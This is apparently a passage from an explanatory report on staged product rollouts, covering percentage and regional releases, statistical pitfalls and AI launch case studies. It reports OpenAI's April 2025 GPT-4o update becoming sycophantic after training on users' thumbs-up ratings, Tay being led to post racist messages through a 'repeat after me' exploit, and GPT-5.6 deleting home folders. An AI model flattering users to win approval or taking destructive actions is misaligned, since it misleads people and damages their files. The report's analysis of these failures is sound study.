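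OpenAI could test its explanation that last-minute changes account for the bad reviews by asking the same reviewers to repeat the same tasks on the released models. If the loops and unfinished work remained, the explanation would be wrong. If they were gone, the company would know it had sent out the test version too early and could record the exact version with every later comment.

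## Percentage rollouts: what a random slice of users shows and misses

A percentage rollout gives a product first to a randomly chosen share of users, rather than to volunteers or to selected partner firms and reviewers. This removes most of the selection bias of an opt-in preview, but a small, short release still differs from a launch in several ways.

### How a company raises the percentage

Engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber describe a typical procedure in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019). They first define the target population, such as everyone in the US who uses version 2.0 of the Android app. They put the new feature behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that turns it on or off for each user. Software then assigns users to groups at random and enlarges the groups each day.

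| Day | New version | Comparison group | Old version, left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Throughout the rollout, the software compares the two groups on measures such as app crashes, successful logins and orders. An engineer who checked an ordinary statistical test every hour for a week would have 168 chances of a false alarm. Uber's system uses a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence so that repeated checks do not raise the false alarm rate.

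If a measure clearly gets worse, the system alerts the developers, and they or the system can turn the feature off. Otherwise the rollout moves to the next stage. The simplest rule for when to expand is to wait a fixed time, such as a day. A second is to size each stage so that the test can detect a given change, such as 2%, within a week. The third is to limit the possible damage, for example by avoiding the loss of trips from more than 1,000 users. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) also sets a budget for harm and sizes each stage so that the rollout is unlikely to use it up.

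The system is good at finding common faults. When Zhao and colleagues added an artificial change of about 5% to data from a real rollout, the system detected it in at least 97% of trials, after 44 to 58 hours on average. They warn that a rollout that triggers no alert could still have a fault, because the group may be too small to reveal it.

The 50% stage gives the most precise estimate. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) explain the rollout rules they developed at LinkedIn. If a share q of users gets the new version and the rest are the comparison group, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). This expression is about 101 at 1% and 4 at 50%, so the margin of error is about five times as wide at 1%.

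LinkedIn staff often made the mistake of keeping an experiment at a low percentage until the results became significant. One week at 10% was more likely to produce a significant result than two weeks at 5%, because a longer test added little precision after the first week, but most people in a company poll chose the two-week test. A smaller test can also be less safe if it runs longer. Two weeks at 10% exposes as many user-days as 1.4 days of full release, while two days at 50% exposes as many as one day. In Xu and colleagues' example, only the 50% test could detect a 1% fall in revenue.

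They therefore recommend moving quickly through stages such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, then staying at 50% for at least a week. A company can add a day at 75% to check that its servers can handle the load. It can also keep a holdout, a small group that goes without the feature for a month or more, to measure long-term effects.

The product may change between rollout stages. Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, describe a LinkedIn advertising tool that improved the main measures in its first stage but reduced spending on campaigns with small audiences. Developers fixed a setting and continued the rollout. A forecast should rely on the last 50% stage because the first one may have tested a different version.

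Mao and Bojinov estimated the value of such changes across 1,065 experiments in early 2019. The improvement between the first stage and the last 50% stage was equivalent to about 20% of that year's growth in a measure of user engagement. The result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068).

### Who is in the slice

Random assignment makes the slice resemble the population it came from, apart from chance differences. In the invented email service with ten million users, a random 1% would include 20,000 enthusiasts and 80,000 other people. If half of the enthusiasts and a fifth of the others sent feedback, as before, measured approval would be about 55%, compared with 79% from the waitlist and a true figure of 48%. The remaining error comes from voluntary feedback, which random access does not fix.

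The slice also represents only the group it was drawn from. A random 1% of paying subscribers cannot show how free users will behave, and a feature that needs a new version of an app reaches only people who have updated. *Understanding Diffusion of Recurrent Innovations* (2021) cites a study of one Android app in which half of the old version's users had not updated a week after the new version came out.

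When LinkedIn replaced its main mobile app in 2015, app stores controlled the release, so the company could not truly assign people to one app or the other, according to *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019). LinkedIn could survey all active users of the old app but only those who had adopted the new one.

Meta avoided the problem during a later rewrite of an iPhone app by putting the old and new versions inside the same download. *Mobile App Rewrites via Dual Boot* (Nijhara, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software chose a version each time the app started. Meta moved users over in waves of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. It tracked new users assigned to the new version separately from existing users who had opted in, and kept a permanent holdout group on the old version.

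This separation matters because the people who opted in are volunteers, even if the same app also contains a randomized test. Meta also treated a decline in the rate of switching back as a sign that the new version was improving, but the rate could have fallen because the people most attached to the old version had already returned to it.

### Heavy users arrive first

Even perfectly random assignment produces data only on people who use the product during the test. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who each visit on a random half of days. A one-day test would include all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so heavy users would make up two thirds of the sample, though they are only half of all users.

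The distortion is larger when light users visit rarely. Suppose a company assigns a new AI assistant to 1,000 daily users and 1,000 people who visit about once a month. If 80% of the daily users like it but only 40% of the monthly visitors do, the true approval rate is 60%.

| Length of test | Daily users seen | Monthly users seen | Approval among those seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 33 | 79% |
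| 7 days | 1,000 | 211 | 73% |
| 14 days | 1,000 | 378 | 69% |
| 28 days | 1,000 | 613 | 65% |

A larger group would not reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues show that it is usually inversely proportional to a test's length, so doubling the length only halves it.

They also propose a correction for measures averaged over users and days. The correction recalculates the result with each day left out in turn and uses the change to estimate what a much longer test would show. If a 14-day test finds an improvement of 5.20% and the 13-day results average 5.25%, the corrected figure is 14 × 5.20 − 13 × 5.25, or 4.55%. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.333, the correction reduced the bias from 0.022 to about −0.002. When the simulated effect also faded as people got used to the feature, the bias fell only from 0.037 to 0.013.

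The method assumes that the new feature does not change how often people visit, a poor assumption if the feature drives people away. It also cannot estimate how people who start using the product only after launch will react.

### Faults too rare for the slice

Suppose a search engine handles a billion queries a day and one query in 50 million triggers a dangerous answer. At full release, it should produce about 20 such answers a day. A 1% rollout would handle ten million queries a day and should produce about one every five days.

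| Share of queries | Expected dangerous answers per day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5% | 1 | 63% |
| 20% | 4 | 98% |
| 50% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 100% | 20 | Almost certain |

On Uber's five-day schedule, the fault would almost certainly occur before full release, but the company would probably not notice. Ten bad answers among 500 million queries cannot measurably change a crash rate or a satisfaction score, so the company would learn of the fault only if someone reported a bad answer. If users report one dangerous answer in 100, the chance of any report during the first four days is about 14%.

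Companies usually assign people, rather than individual queries, to a rollout slice, so some faults will not appear however long a stage lasts. If a fault affects only 50 users with an unusual combination of settings, a 1% slice has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and keeping the same people in the slice for another month will not change that. The company would have to enlarge the slice, draw new people, or recreate the unusual settings in its own tests.

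### Publicity and copycats

A small slice also limits how many people can join in when someone finds a funny or alarming answer. Suppose each post showing such an answer makes 50 readers want to try the same question, and one in ten of those who get a similar answer posts it too. If everyone has the feature, each post leads to five more, and the question spreads quickly. If only 1% have it, each post leads to 0.05 more, and the question stops spreading.

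In this example, the joke starts to spread once more than 20% of people have the feature. At 50%, each post would lead to 2.5 more, so a long enough stage at that level might reveal the problem. A one-day stage might end before many people had seen the first post. This may be why Google's March 2024 test on a small share of ordinary searches did not prepare it for the absurd questions people asked after AI Overviews launched.

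Comparing users with and without the feature doesn't measure the effect of publicity, because posts about the feature reach both groups. The test can also miss the effect of an announcement, since companies often test quietly and then advertise the launch. Testers can partly make up for this by trying thousands of variations on the prompts that produced the strangest answers in the first stage, as an amused or hostile public would.

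### Effects that depend on scale

Some products work differently when everyone has them. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, studied this on Roblox, an online gaming platform that recommends games to its users. They define algorithm adaptation bias as the effect measured in a partial test minus the effect a full launch would have.

During a small test, the old system still determines which games become popular and produces most of the data used to train both systems. Game creators have little reason to adapt their work to a system that few people see, and players in the test may not find enough others for a multiplayer game. Zheng and Zhao argue that a small test therefore usually underestimates the new system.

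Zheng and Zhao report that a redesign of game thumbnails had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but had a positive effect afterwards. They suggest that creators updated their images to suit the new format, and that the recommendation system then showed those games more often. Changes to the ranking system also had small benefits before launch and larger ones afterwards. Zheng and Zhao did not publish the sizes of these differences or explain how they measured the later effects, so other causes remain possible.

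An AI assistant that takes notes for a team has a simpler version of the problem. If a random 1% of users get the assistant, a tester with ten colleagues has only about a 10% chance that any of them has it too. If the assistant is useful only when several people share its notes, most testers will find it pointless. The company could instead assign whole teams at random.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If a search engine shows AI summaries on every results page, website owners have a strong reason to write pages that the summaries will quote, including misleading ones. They would have little reason to do this if the summaries appeared on only 1% of searches.

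Zheng and Zhao suggest training each version only on data from its own group of users, which is expensive, and comparing results at different stages of the rollout, including one at 50%. If the benefit grows with each stage, it will probably grow further at full release. But even at 50%, half the users still have the old system.

### Novelty that wears off

People may try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, or dislike a change until they get used to it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants agreed that effects commonly change in size after the first few days, but they disagreed about how often this would change a decision. In one test at Pinterest, notification badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the increase later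 shrank to 2.5%.

Effects rarely change direction as a test runs longer. Researchers at Netflix found that in 95% of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. However, companies tend to stop tests early when effects are very large, so tests that run for months are not typical.

The exceptions matter for AI products because they often involve quality. Facebook removed some of its safeguards against low-quality posts, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. The reverse happened at YouTube when it ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was above that of the comparison group.

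Most online experiments last two weeks or less, so they would have favored clickbait in both cases. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. They also note that short-term results can be a poor guide to new products and radical changes, and many AI launches fit that description.

### The wrong measure: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, passed a small A/B test. The update might also have passed a larger or longer test, because the problem was what the company measured.

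The update changed how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and made other changes intended to improve the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

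Before release, the company ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns.

Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some felt that its behavior was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had not asked these testers to look for it. The company relied on the favorable numbers despite the testers' subjective doubts.

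OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

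A two-day rollout left little time to learn from each stage. LinkedIn's rules would have kept the update at 50% for at least a week. But more time would have helped only if someone had been checking the right evidence, such as the user feedback and internal signals OpenAI was reviewing by Sunday.

The test also shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by counting them. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people give a thumbs-up to a candid opinion of their business plan and 85 do so for a flattering one. An A/B test will show a 15-point improvement, however bad the plans are. Meng's identity does not cover this error, because it assumes that the recorded answers measure what the company wants to know. OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT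 changes over time.

The system message may have been a second cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI did not say whether people in the A/B test had received the same message. If they had not, they tested a different product from the one everyone got.

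### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

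The company also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users would give direct feedback. Volunteers can describe behavior that a thumbs-up count doesn't capture, so this phase could catch another odd personality. But their approval doesn't reliably predict how the wider public will react, for the same reasons as in any other opt-in preview.

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in stages by customer type. The company does not seem to have published the rollout percentages it uses for ChatGPT updates, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now waits longer between stages than it did in April 2025.

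OpenAI has described a method, called Deployment Simulation, for testing a model on realistic requests before any user receives it. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply from each and has the new model write another. It then searches the new replies for new kinds of failure and estimates how common each would be. After release, it can check these estimates against real conversations.

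*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a test on GPT-5.4. Among types of failure whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A baseline built from deliberately difficult requests was right 54% of the time.

Like a random slice, the simulation is based on what ordinary users do, but it exposes nobody to the new model. It would probably have produced many flattering replies from the April 2025 update, though OpenAI would still have had to recognize the flattery as a fault. Past conversations cannot include questions that people will ask only after a launch, and replacing one reply does not show how a person would respond to weeks of praise.

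The method is hardest to apply to agents that use tools, because their behavior depends on files, connected services and networks that a replay has to imitate. GPT-5.6's deletion of home folders depended on this kind of detail.

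## Regional rollouts: when one country stands in for others

A regional rollout, which opens a product in one country or group of countries first, avoids the main weakness of an opt-in preview because it includes people who would never have joined a waitlist. But its users all live in that region, and even data from ten million Americans cannot show how Indonesians will use the product.

### Why companies start in one place

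A product may work in only one language, or need adapting for different countries that share a language. Amazon brought Alexa+, the AI version of its voice assistant, to the UK in March 2026. MacRumors (2026) reported that engineers, linguists and speech scientists in Cambridge had worked on a British version that understands "cuppa" and "knackered".

Laws also differ between countries. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026 but did not bring them to most of Europe until August. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* attributes the delay to EU privacy law, which usually requires explicit consent for personalized ads. Google also started in the US with Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini chatbot draw on a person's email and photos. The later worldwide release left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according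 to PhoneArena's *Google is expanding one of the best Gemini features across the world*.

Opening one country at a time also limits the load on a company's servers and confines early embarrassment to one market. But warnings can stay in that market too. A user in India complained about the replies of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot in 2022, to no effect, and American testers received similar replies three months later.

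Companies can also choose the order of countries by expected revenue. An analyst at Enders Analysis, quoted in Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’: OpenAI offers ChatGPT ads to new markets*, noted that the UK, Japan and Brazil have relatively high online advertising and larger ChatGPT audiences. If a company starts where it expects a product to do best, the results will probably make its forecast for other countries too optimistic, as happened with Opower's first utilities.

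### What Copilot users did in 227 countries and territories

Microsoft's Bing Copilot was free and available almost everywhere in 2024, which makes it useful for comparing countries. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) drew a random sample of up to 250 users per country from April to September 2024, and up to 20 conversations from each user. They excluded users with fewer than five conversations and countries with fewer than 50 users, leaving 54,841 people and 686,722 conversations.

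A language model summarized each person's conversations, then used the summary to label every conversation as schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. Two human reviewers who labeled the same conversations agreed on only 69.8% of them, and the model agreed with one of the reviewers on 73.8%.

Schooling was the main use for most of the sampled users in two thirds of the countries. It was more common in poorer countries, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between schooling and national income per person (−1 would mean that ranking countries by schooling exactly reversed their ranking by income). Paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69).

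These correlations are strong, but squaring them shows that income accounts for only about 41% of the variation in countries' ranks for schooling and 48% for leisure. A company that adjusted its forecast for national income alone would therefore miss more than half of the differences between countries.

Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations for the gap. Students may be the first people to adopt AI everywhere, and poorer countries may be at an earlier stage of adoption. People in richer countries may do their paid work on chatbots they pay for and use Copilot for other things. Or people in different countries may need different things. If the first explanation is right, use in poorer countries will become more varied as adoption spreads and the gap will shrink, but if the third is right, the gap will last.

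Anthropic found similar patterns for schooling and leisure in its November 2025 data on Claude. Coursework made up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, and personal use a larger share in richer ones. But work was more common in richer countries on Claude, and in poorer countries on Copilot. People in richer countries may be using chatbots other than Copilot for paid work, though neither study tested this. A company could therefore mispredict how people in a new country will use its chatbot, even with data from that country on another company's chatbot.

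The five-conversation minimum limits what the Copilot study can predict about a mass rollout. Daepp and Slaughter wanted to study people who found the chatbot useful enough to return, so they left out the many who tried it only a few times. Someone who gave up after getting a poor answer in a language Copilot handled badly would not be in the data. The sample also includes about as many people from a small island as from India, so it is useful for comparing countries but doesn't represent Copilot's users as a whole.

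### English where the model spoke little else

Daepp and Slaughter also identified the language of each conversation. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was generally lower than the estimated share of people who know English. In much of Asia and Africa it was higher, although the estimates of who knows English are rough.

One study compared how often people used each language with the average score of 15 language models on a test in that language. People rarely used languages with an average score below about 65 out of 100, generally less than a hundredth as often as English, even when those languages have many millions of speakers. Above that threshold, use rose with the score. The average was 64.6 for the European and American languages in the comparison, 58.1 for the Asian and Oceanian ones and 41.3 for the African ones. African languages were almost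 absent from the conversations.

An English-first release could hide demand for other languages. If nearly everyone in a country writes in English because the model is bad at their own language, the company might wrongly conclude that a local version is unnecessary. It would also be judging the product mostly by how people who know English use it, and in many countries those people are probably better educated than average.

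The model's behavior can also vary by language. Search Engine Journal's *Lost In Translation* describes a July 2026 study in which Anthropic examined about 310,000 conversations in 20 languages. Claude's replies leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigor in English and Russian. Testing tone only in English could therefore miss a problem that appears only in Hindi.

### What a US-first release would get wrong

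A forecast based on a release in one rich country would probably underestimate how much people elsewhere use an assistant for schoolwork. Suppose 20% of users in that country use it mainly for schoolwork, compared with 50% in the poorer countries where 70% of its eventual users live. The worldwide share would then be 41%, about twice the forecast. These numbers are invented, but data from both Copilot and Claude also show a larger share of schoolwork use in poorer countries.

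Reweighting could correct this if the company knew how many of its later users would be students, and if students everywhere used the assistant in the same way. It usually knows neither before launch. Heavy use for schoolwork would also mean a sharper drop in use during school holidays and more complaints about cheating than a US trial suggested.

Differences within a country don't necessarily resemble differences between countries. In Anthropic's data, Claude succeeded more often in US states where requests took more schooling to understand, but the pattern was reversed across countries. The state pattern disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for other factors. The international pattern may arise because people in better-educated countries attempt harder tasks. A company that used only the American pattern to adjust its forecast for other countries would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

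Worldwide averages can also mislead. By June 2025, ChatGPT no longer had more users with masculine names than feminine ones overall, but OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that a gender gap remains in India, though it has begun to narrow. The same report puts India above the global median for use of every OpenAI tool it measured except Voice Mode. Yet PPC Land (2025) attributes Google's launch of AI Mode in India partly to high use of voice and image search there, so people who like searching by voice may not want spoken conversations with a chatbot.

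### XiaoIce and Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft learned how poorly success in one country could predict success in another. It had released XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China on May 29, 2014. Within 72 hours people had added it to 1.5 million group chats, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). By early 2016 Microsoft reported 40 million users.

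Encouraged by this, Microsoft built Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, and put it on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company had stress-tested it, added filters and run user studies, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* recounts. Within hours Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline the next day. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

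Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Part of the problem was that Tay would post whatever anyone typed after "repeat after me," as Walker (2016) explains in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made a "critical oversight" about the attack. Fortune (2016) noted that he did not say what the oversight was.

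One explanation for the difference is China's control of online speech. Peter Bright, a technology journalist quoted in Santa Clara University's comparison of the two chatbots, suggested that censorship and users' resulting caution may have protected XiaoIce. He said nobody could have taught it about the Tiananmen Square massacre because censors would have deleted the messages.

But XiaoIce had trouble in China too. In 2017 Tencent removed it from its messaging service QQ after it told a user that its "China dream" was to go to America, according to *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017). No one gave an official reason, according to TechNode (2017), and the version on WeChat, another Tencent service, kept running. Because the US scandal was over a chatbot's racism and the Chinese one was apparently over political disloyalty, a test in either country would have been poor preparation for the other.

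Tay's design and open access probably explain more of its failure than its location does. The repeat command would have worked in any country where people wanted to abuse it. Every successful attempt was public on Twitter, so others could copy it within minutes. Microsoft's next English-speaking chatbot, Zo, refused to discuss politics and religion and stayed on social networks from 2016 to 2019, according to the AI Incident Database. This suggests Microsoft could have launched a safer chatbot for the same audience instead of Tay.

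Open access can't fully explain why Tay failed on Twitter, because XiaoIce also ran on Weibo, a similar public network. The two chatbots differed in country, platform and design, so nobody can measure how much each difference mattered. The country probably mattered mostly because XiaoIce's popularity in China made Microsoft too confident, though it was weak evidence of how many Americans would try to break a chatbot for fun.

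Microsoft also seems to have overlooked evidence from its companion chatbot, XiaoIce, that people sometimes talk to chatbots for hours. Zhou and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, reported an average of 23 conversational turns per session, though an average from a companion would have been a poor forecast for a search tool. They also reported that the longest text conversation lasted more than 29 hours in China, 17 in Japan and almost 24 in the US. Five years later, Microsoft said it had not expected people to hold hours-long personal conversations with Bing's chatbot.

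### Country-by-country releases in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have recently released AI products country by country, but none seems to have published results that allow a fair comparison between the first country and later ones.

ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, is the closest example of one country's rollout standing in for others. OpenAI launched it in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.50. According to Android Authority, the number of paying subscribers in India more than doubled within a month, and Indonesia got Go next. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* that early results from countries with Go informed its decision to sell the plan everywhere, including in the US at $8 a month. The company gave no growth figures for individual countries that got Go later. The doubling in India also depends on how few people paid before, so it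 is weak evidence about the US, where the more expensive plans were probably already more popular.

Later data from India would not help much either. Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India* reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free there for a year, so uptake in India no longer shows how many people would pay for it.

Amazon (2026) reports that Alexa+ expanded from the US to eleven more countries before it reached Japan on October 29, 2026. An Amazon vice president told TechRadar that early customers used it two to three times as much as the old Alexa. Amazon does not appear to have published that comparison for any country that got Alexa+ later.

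When Google announced AI Mode's arrival in India, it claimed that AI Overviews had raised use by more than 10% in "our biggest markets like the U.S. and India" for the kinds of searches that show them. This single figure hides any difference between the two countries. Google tested AI Mode with Indian volunteers for just two weeks before opening it to everyone there (Google, 2025).

ChatGPT's ads have spread to 89 countries, but The Business Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* gives only worldwide totals, so it can't be used to compare countries. Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries in late 2026, but advertisers cannot see AI Mode's results separately, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (2026).

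### Region or percentage

| | Regional rollout | Percentage rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the product | Everyone in one place | A random share of users everywhere it is on offer |
| What the company compares | The first country with others, or with its own past | Users with and without the product, at the same time |
| Languages and laws tested | Those of the first country | Those of every country in the slice |
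| Publicity | Most local readers of a viral post can try the product | Few readers can try it |
| Effects between users | Colleagues, friends and local businesses can adapt together | Mostly hidden while the slice is small |

A percentage rollout measures a product's effect much better than a launch in one country, which has no randomly chosen comparison group. If searches rise after a launch in Brazil, the cause could be the product, an election or a rival's outage.

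Researchers estimate a launch's effect in the first country by comparing changes there with changes elsewhere over the same period. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did this with language editions of Wikipedia, leaving out Spanish partly because many Americans read it. The comparison doesn't show whether the next country will respond in the same way.

A regional launch is better than a random sample of users for studying publicity. In the earlier invented example, each post about a funny answer led to five more posts if every reader had the feature. If a company launches in a country with 5% of its users, and 90% of the people who read posts written there also live there, each post leads to 4.5 more. The joke spreads almost as fast as it would after a mass rollout. If the company instead gave the feature to a random 5% of users worldwide, each post would lead to 0.25 more, and the joke would die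 out.

AI Overviews had a small test in March 2024, and then a US launch that worked as a regional test for other countries. The small test had not prepared Google for the questions about eating rocks, but these spread while overviews were a default only in the US, so Google could make fixes before expanding to other countries.

XiaoIce's spread through group chats also depended on nearly everyone being able to use it. If Microsoft had given it to a random 1% of people, most of those who saw it in one group could not have added it to another. Microsoft would have underestimated XiaoIce's popularity and the number of servers it needed.

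A company can combine a randomized test with a country-wide launch by giving the product to a random half of one country for two weeks, then opening it to everyone there. The first stage measures the product's effect, and the second shows how people react once they can all try it and talk about it. The next country should differ in income and language, and the company should write down its forecast before launching there. If the forecast is badly wrong, the company has learned not to rely much on the first country's results when predicting a third.
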